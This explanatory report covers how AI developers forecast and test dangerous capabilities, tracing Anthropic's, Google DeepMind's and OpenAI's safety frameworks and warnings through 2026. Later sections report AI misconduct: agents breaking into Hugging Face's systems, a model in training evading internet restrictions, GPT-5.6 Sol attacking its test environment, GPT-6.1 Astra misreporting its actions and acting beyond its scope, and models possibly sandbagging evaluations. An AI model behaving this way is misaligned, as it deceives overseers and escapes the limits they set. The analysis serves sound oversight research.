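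The cause of the acceleration is still unsettled, and it matters for the next forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributes very roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, a developer that knows its budget for the next run already has much of what it needs for a forecast, but if METR is right, the developer also has to predict how much its current models will improve the methods it uses to train the next one.

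## Testing at intervals with a safety margin: the company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies in 2023 and 2024 that relied more on repeated tests than on forecasts. Each company planned to test its models whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and to respond once a model reached a level somewhat below the dangerous one. A developer using this method does not have to predict the next model's score, but still has to estimate how much a model can gain between two tests, which is also hard.

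### Anthropic's rule of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Only the second condition had a numerical threshold, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

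Anthropic promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, with the aim that a model that only just triggered them would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

The margin had to be larger than the step between tests. If D is the dangerous level, the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, to just under two thirds of D. It then triggers the test while still below the dangerous level. It can grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching D, which gives staff some time to finish their evaluations while training continues.

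If a model triggered the tests and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch on the measures and continue training. It would pause training if the measures were not ready, and work out whether the tests had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

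In the same document, Anthropic promised to produce internal forecasts of a model's capabilities before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. The forecasts were meant to inform people such as executives and the board, and were "not hard commitments". Anthropic did not promise to show them to anyone outside the company.

### How long a fourfold step lasts

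The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months per step = 12 × log(size of step) / log(growth in a year)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold step takes 12 × 0.60, or about seven months. The table gives the number of months for other steps and growth rates.

| Growth in a year | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
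| 35 times | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The second row uses Anthropic's rough October 2024 estimate of the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly increase in training compute by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for better post-training, and called the post-training figure informal. The bottom row shows about two years of that progress in one year, which Anthropic would then have regarded as a dramatic acceleration. At that pace, a company testing at every fourfold step would need five rounds of tests a year.

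These are averages over a year, and growth within a single training run is much faster. Suppose a developer's last model was just below the trigger, and its next run will use ten times the effective compute over 100 days at a constant rate. The new model catches up with the old one on day 10. A test falls due on day 40, when the model has four times the old one's effective compute, and it passes the sixfold margin on day 60. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for testing and the decision that follows, which here would last until about day 70. Unless the developer paused the run, the model could become dangerous before then.

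The example is simplified, because an unfinished model has not had its full post-training and may not improve in proportion to the compute spent. But it shows why a developer that tests at intervals still benefits from a forecast. If the developer knows before training that the run will probably use up the margin, it can schedule a pause on day 40 or finish its safeguards before day 1.

### The assumption that warning signs come first

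Testing at intervals works only if a model shows some milder, detectable ability before it gains the dangerous one, and if the gap between the two is larger than the interval between tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers cannot currently show that either condition holds.

They accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers do not understand how capabilities arise well enough to show that a given warning sign must come before the dangerous ability, and they cannot predict the size of the gap between them. The two might appear together because both depend on the same underlying improvement, or a model might go from showing few of the warning signs to showing all of them after a small increase in scale.

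In the Stanford hint experiments, scores on school mathematics problems rose from about 2% to 26% over roughly a tenfold increase in compute. Testing at every fourfold increase would have put at least one test in between, so the developer would probably have noticed the rise. This schedule would have been less useful for Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which accuracy fell below chance before it recovered, because a developer watching for a warning sign would have seen the ability getting weaker.

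According to Barnett and Thiergart, the method also assumes that the developer has thought of every way the next model could cause harm, that its tests bring out the model's full ability, and that it tracks everything that improves models, including data quality and training methods as well as compute. The second assumption fails if the model deliberately does badly on the tests. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can work out what a human attacker would need. They are much more pessimistic about a model acting on its own, since it might use methods that no human had considered.

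They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them and have outside experts review the justifications. Development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. Because they also think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, their proposal would halt most frontier training runs. They and the companies disagree mainly about whether to accept that result.

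Anthropic had conceded in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict any margin. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

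Smooth improvement is a reasonable defence if the dangerous ability itself improves smoothly. However, Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute through loss on a test set, and a task score can rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly. A sixfold margin in effective compute may therefore correspond to a large difference in ability on one task and a very small one on another.

### What Anthropic changed in 2024

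In version 2.0 of the policy, effective October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold step but dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the right margin. It also replaced the three-month rule with a six-month one. Under the old rule, teams put frequent testing ahead of improving their methods, and they still finished one round three days late.

The new process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure those improvements.

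Six months is a long interval at the pace of later years, because if time horizons double every four months, they almost triple in six. Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training. If he is right, a developer in that position could also have gone a long time without triggering a test based on pretraining.

A model that met either condition went through a full assessment. Anthropic's staff had to identify the likely routes to harm, run tests and show that realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They also had to forecast informally how much the model's test results would improve before the next round. Anthropic hoped these forecasts would eventually become accurate enough to guide its decisions about risk.

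This forecast replaced the one Anthropic had promised to make before each training run. It starts from a model that staff have already tested and covers only the period until the next test. That makes it easier to get right, but it may be of little use for predicting the capabilities of a new model with a different design and far more compute. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

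The most important change was to the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would respond when a model triggered a test. Under version 2.0, staff had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and if they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic warned in a footnote that models might for a substantial period be too capable to clear, even if they could not be shown to be close to a threshold.

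### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reached that position within eight months, after a public warning that provides a rare chance to check a developer's forecast. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 safeguards. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that, based on the model's results on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for it.

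When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, it said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under version 2.0, that was enough to require ASL-3. However, Anthropic later reported uplift ratios for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and Opus 4's was well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which suggests a real gain.

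The warning proved correct about the safeguards, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic can forecast capabilities. It gave a "substantial probability" instead of a number, so nobody can score it. "Next model" was also ambiguous, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic itself also decided whether the prediction had come true, after it had been preparing ASL-3 safeguards for well over a year.

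It is also unclear whether Anthropic made this forecast before training began. The models came out three months apart, so Anthropic may well have already been training Opus 4 when it published the warning. The warning was still useful because it gave outsiders about three months' notice that Anthropic might soon be unable to rule out serious help from its models with such weapons.

### Google DeepMind's alerts and OpenAI's draft

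Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches one such level, as quoted by METR, when it can give groups with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add to expected harm at a severe scale.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the critical level, so that it can notice when a model is getting close. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it put more weight on adjusting the alert threshold or testing more often if progress became too fast for the safety margin. An alert works as a short-range forecast that a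 model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first critical level in cybersecurity, but not the level itself. It thought that revised versions of the model might reach that level in the following months, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In November 2025, it still placed the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level.

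The long gap between the alert and the critical level has at least two possible explanations. The margin may be generous, which would mean the method is working as intended, or the critical level may be so loosely defined that Google DeepMind can keep judging its models to be below it. An outsider cannot tell which is right without seeing how the company gets from test results to its verdict.

OpenAI allowed the least growth in effective compute between tests. In its draft Preparedness Framework (Beta), published in December 2023, it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or it made a major algorithmic advance. With tenfold growth a year, that means a test about every three and a half months. OpenAI also wanted to forecast how risks would develop, so that it could start safety and security work early enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less confident that year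 about predicting capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart quote him telling the Financial Times, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us."

In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI tied its assessments to new frontier models and other substantial advances instead of a fixed multiple of compute. According to METR, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. The "Critical" rule makes a forecast more useful, because OpenAI would need the safeguards ready by the time the model crosses the threshold, which could happen in the middle of a training run. OpenAI has issued several warnings about upcoming models since version 2 came out.

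Other companies' policies vary a good deal. Of the twelve in METR's December 2025 survey, nine cover how often the company will test its models, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven deal with getting a model to show its full ability.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced the whole structure with version 3.0 in February 2026. The main instruments are now Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic sets no compute interval for testing, no fixed safety margin and no requirement to forecast a model's capabilities before a training run.

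Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic sets out the evidence on its abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a new internal model, which it is already using by then, significantly raises the risks of sabotage or automated research.

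| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Safety margin | Forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold step and every three months | Sixfold, as a target | Internal, before each run | Test results after release, where possible |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Every fourfold step or six months of other gains | No fixed size | Informal, up to the next tests | Summaries on release, and plans for later assessments |
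| 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, and after significant jumps | No fixed size | None required before a run | Redacted Risk Reports and a Roadmap |

None of these versions requires Anthropic to tell the public before training how capable it expects a model to be. Version 3.4 still involves some forecasting, since the threshold for automated AI research can apply if Anthropic expects the rate of progress to double. Each Risk Report also has to include plans for monitoring the risks. Anthropic regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, on developments including model training. It could give the Trust a forecast before training without having to publish it.

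The Roadmap also contains a different kind of forecast, about safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It stated "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anyone can check a forecast that gives a defined result, a date and a level of confidence, though a percentage would have been better than "moderate". Anthropic could forecast capabilities in the same form.

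Critics objected mainly to what the new version left out. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's previous commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

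Anthropic replies that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused alone, companies with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. It now promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold while it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have stronger safety measures than its own. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. The argument about competitors is a serious reason to drop a promise to pause, but a much weaker reason to drop the forecast, since an internal forecast would not slow the company down in a race and might help it prepare.

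Thresholds without fixed tests are also hard to apply. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. An outsider would therefore need to know both the overall rate of progress and AI's contribution to it to judge how close Anthropic is to the threshold.

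In November 2026, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, close to the doubling in the definition. The same month, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This part may be the research threshold, but Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary and not good evidence for the details.

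Anthropic has since postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and other safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company did not announce that any threshold required the delay. It said that no incident had prompted it, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Starting therefore depends on the state of the safeguards, and to judge whether they are good enough, Anthropic needs some expectation of what the new model will be able to do.

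## OpenAI's warnings about coming models, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI warned four times between February 2025 and August 2026 that a coming model would or might cross one of its capability thresholds, whereas Anthropic's warning before Claude Opus 4 was a single case. Each time, OpenAI applied that threshold's safeguards to a new model within five months. This record is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because OpenAI never gave a probability and named the model only in the last warning, after it had built the model.

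OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new ones.

### Biology: from "on the cusp" to ChatGPT agent

In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help with known biological threats. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", but did not say which ones. In April it released the reasoning model o3, which it still placed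 below High.

OpenAI was firmer on 18 June, when it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company expected this of "some of the successors" of o3 but gave no exact date, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

In mid-July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June it had conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a biological weapon.

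The June warning came only a month before the release, so ChatGPT agent was almost certainly in training or finished by then. In the same post, OpenAI says it runs tests during frontier training to get regular snapshots of a model's capabilities. If OpenAI based the warning on such snapshots, it was an early warning about a model already in progress. The February statement is more likely to have been a forecast made before training, since it came almost five months before the release. But OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT agent's training dates, so an outsider can't tell whether training had started by then.

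### Cybersecurity: from High to Critical

In December 2025 OpenAI issued a similar warning about cybersecurity. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws ("zero-days"), or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

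OpenAI's main evidence was a rise in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected coming models to "continue on this trajectory" but did not predict a score. It could have calculated one from the earlier results. The odds of success had risen about 8.6-fold in three months, and another rise of the same size would bring the score to about 96% by February 2026.

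Such a forecast would have been easy to check but would have shown little about the threshold, which concerns real attacks rather than exercises. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for extended periods. He added that a defended system would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The abilities that prompted the warning were therefore some way from those in the threshold's definition.

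About a week later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged that the model did not reach High. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

OpenAI's next warning concerned a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Astra clearly existed by then, since OpenAI had announced the previous Sunday that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

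On 1 September OpenAI went further and stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A model can meet it in two ways:

- It can find zero-day flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

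OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

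This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered for either High designation. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the published examples come from very few systems and the definition requires "many".

### The warnings compared

OpenAI gave no probability in any of the four warnings.

| Warning | What OpenAI wrote | State of the model | Time to designation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
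| February 2025, biology | Expects models to cross High "in the near future" | No model named, and training dates unpublished | Almost five months | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution |
| June 2025, biology | Expects upcoming models to reach High | No model named, but ChatGPT agent was probably in training or finished | One month | Same designation |
| December 2025, cybersecurity | Plans "as though each new model could reach" High | No model named, but GPT-5.3-Codex was probably in training | Eight weeks | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
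| August 2026, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI had built and tested Astra | 25 days | OpenAI concluded that Astra met Critical |

By a strict standard, none of these statements was an advance forecast, because OpenAI never named a training run it had not yet started. In August, it was assessing an existing model. The other three statements were general expectations about a group of models, some of which OpenAI may not have begun to train. In December, it described only a planning assumption and did not claim to expect the next model to reach High.

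The June warning comes closest to what Belfield asks companies to say about risk thresholds. Officials could learn from it which danger to prepare for, but not which model would pose it, when, or how likely OpenAI thought it was.

The warnings were still of some use, because people can start preparing defences on a vague warning. In June OpenAI announced a meeting on biological defence for the following month, with government researchers and non-profits. In December it announced an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders, and said that it would soon give vetted defenders better access to its models.

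OpenAI appears to have given no public warning about the Critical threshold until it had a model that might have reached it. This timing delayed its work, because its policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI had to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. If OpenAI had forecast in the spring that the next model had, say, a one-in-three chance of reaching Critical, it could have begun moving jobs before it had the model. A forecast would not have prevented all of the delay, because part of the work followed from a security incident in July.

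### What "cannot rule out" means

A company can often rule out a capability by showing that a model fails at something easier. If a model can't find flaws in ordinary software, it is very unlikely to find them in hardened systems. Once the model succeeds at the easier task, the company can no longer use this argument and has to write that it cannot rule the capability out.

When a company uses this phrase, readers learn that its evidence no longer supports the claim that the model is below the threshold, but not how likely the model is to be above it. Suppose a company rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% sure the model lacks it. It would use the same three words whether it put the chance of the capability at 6% or 90%. A government might want to know about the first case but would probably act only on the second.

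Readers also cannot tell whether the model improved or the tests became too easy to measure its capabilities. A score of 100% on ExploitBench would not distinguish Astra from a much stronger model. If a company does not keep its tests hard enough, it will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, even for a model that is not very dangerous. In its August statement, OpenAI wrote of "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity, which suggests that the model had improved, but it published no scores until September.

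OpenAI at least kept testing Astra and settled the question within 25 days, whereas Anthropic had left it open when it put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had attached a probability to its August statement, anyone could have compared it with the conclusion.

The statement also had immediate practical effects. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing, slowed Astra's development and told the US government of its plans to delay the release. It could take these steps without knowing that Astra was at Critical. "Cannot rule out" can be a good trigger for safeguards, but it is a poor way to report a forecast, because a company that has to act at a 6% chance has no reason to work out whether the chance is 60%.

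### Why precaution makes a warning hard to prove wrong

OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that a model would reach High. It then treated ChatGPT agent as High because it was not confident enough to do without the safeguards, but it had not determined that the model reached that level. Readers easily mistake the second decision for confirmation of the prediction. Axios, for example, later described the June warning and added that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

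The more cautious a company is, the more often its warnings will seem correct. In another invented example, a company applies High safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. It warns about ten models and applies the safeguards to all ten, but only three have the ability. The public sees only the High designations, so it would count all ten warnings as correct instead of three.

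The missing dates make the problem worse. The prediction "Upcoming models will reach High" is wrong only if no model ever does, which was unlikely given how fast capabilities were rising. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High a week after the December warning, but this did not contradict the warning, because OpenAI had written only that each new model *could* reach that level.

Precautionary designation can still be a sound safety rule. When the possible harm is an epidemic, adding unnecessary safeguards is a much less harmful mistake than leaving out necessary ones. Uplift studies are also slow, and OpenAI was still investing in them when it wrote its June post. But a designation made on these grounds is the company's own decision, so it can't be used to test the company's forecast. For that, OpenAI would have needed to predict something it would measure anyway, such as a score on a laboratory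 test.

OpenAI has also kept its precautionary wording. In *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a later model, the company is again "treating this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, as it did for GPT-5.5. The newer model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the relevant tests, and scored 63.2% against 55.8% on one set of laboratory tasks. These results are a good reason to keep the safeguards, but they do not show whether either model could help a novice make a weapon, so it is still hard to judge whether the biology warnings of 2025 were right.

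### The RL run that OpenAI held back

In August 2026 OpenAI came closer to gathering evidence about a model before training it. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned RL run for longer. The previous month, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

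On 18 August OpenAI said the large run would wait while it did smaller training runs and evaluations. It wanted to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked, and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

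OpenAI could have used its smaller runs to estimate what the large one would produce, much as researchers forecast a large model's performance from a series of small ones. It may have done so internally, but the purposes it gave in public all concerned behaviour and safeguards. It published neither an expected capability nor the results of the smaller runs, so only an evaluator placed inside the company could have judged whether those results justified the restart.

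It is also unclear whether OpenAI gathered the evidence before the run began. In the August post, OpenAI described the run as "planned" and on hold. In September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused", which suggests that training had already begun and that OpenAI had a partly trained model when it gathered the evidence. The case still shows that a leading developer can delay its largest run to learn from smaller ones, even though OpenAI said the wider security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

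### What OpenAI asks for before training

On 28 September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, as in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

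According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Mowshowitz names the reviewers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would like to add the board and members of the technical staff. His summary of the guidelines also lists analysis of earlier runs, tests of the model's alignment under worst-case conditions, and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

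The guidelines that Mowshowitz lists don't include a forecast of the model's capabilities. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* doesn't mention one either, and says the proposal rests on alignment, containment and monitoring. A manager could apparently approve a training run without seeing a written estimate of what the model would be able to do afterward.

A serious safety case would still need such an estimate. A team that shows its safeguards can contain today's model has not shown that they will contain the model it will have after six more weeks of RL. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it attributes the difficulty of AI safety cases to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". By contrast, an aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it.

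The proposal is narrower than Belfield's because it covers RL but not pretraining. OpenAI could pretrain a far larger base model without writing any of this documentation. The word "continuing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean starting the next run in a series or carrying on with one already in progress.

OpenAI described its wider process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research (which includes training), use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access", and the board's safety committee may oversee the decision.

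The first of these reviews comes when a model is about to leave the research stage. By then staff can measure its capabilities, so the reviews do not require a forecast before training. Testing at intervals has the same gap.

Incidents have stopped OpenAI's training more often than expectations about capability have. The two-week pause in the summer followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its internet restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The slowdown on Astra is the exception, though OpenAI based it on tests of a model it had already built. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed at the end of November to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which would at least tie them to a quantity that developers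 know how to forecast.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a capability forecast

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra, but by the end of the month it had shelved the new model because of how it behaved in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model was more deceptive and more prone to exceed its scope. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

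A perfect forecast of the model's scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity would not have revealed either problem. Nor would OpenAI's thresholds, because High and Critical describe what a model can do if somebody directs it or if it acts on its own. OpenAI says a model at Astra's level could cause severe cyber harm in two ways: criminals could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The danger from misuse depends largely on the model's ability and the safeguards around it. To estimate the danger from unauthorised actions, a developer also has to know the model's tendency to take them.

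That inclination may not change steadily from one version to the next. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. When OpenAI gave its models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse on the measures that Jain described, which a forecast extending the earlier improvement would have missed.

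OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL and use it for later models in the GPT-6 series, so it seems to think that different RL could avoid the faults. If so, a forecast based on the base model's loss would be the same for the shelved version and for a successor that OpenAI considers safe to release. Smaller RL runs like those of August might give some early warning of deception, if it already appears at small scale. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model after training.

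## OpenAI's published loss figures and the proposal for common limits, November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Pachocki used the figures to argue for common limits, under which developers would agree on a level of loss and not go past it until they could monitor such models better. He also named a range of loss, a little below the latest figures, in which he expects new abilities to appear, though he does not know what they will be.

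### What OpenAI measured

The figures are log-perplexities on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so the figures are roughly comparable. But nobody outside OpenAI has the code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or test another company's model on it.

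Pachocki matches several values to abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) both give the lower values in the table. The conversions in the two middle columns assume natural logarithms. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens.

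| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A run of answers to open mathematical problems |
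| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

He argues for watching this number because benchmarks stop being informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's day, and most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, but loss is a useful measure for all these models. In OpenAI's post, he describes later work such as RL as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created.

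The loss stayed flat for a long time after GPT-4, as Mowshowitz pointed out, and has fallen quickly only since GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain date the change in pace to February 2026 and leave the unreleased model out of their fit.

The flat stretch has an ordinary explanation. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had around 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the earlier trend in size would have occupied about half of them for three months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Pachocki attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to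 automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

### Abilities that nobody had placed on the curve

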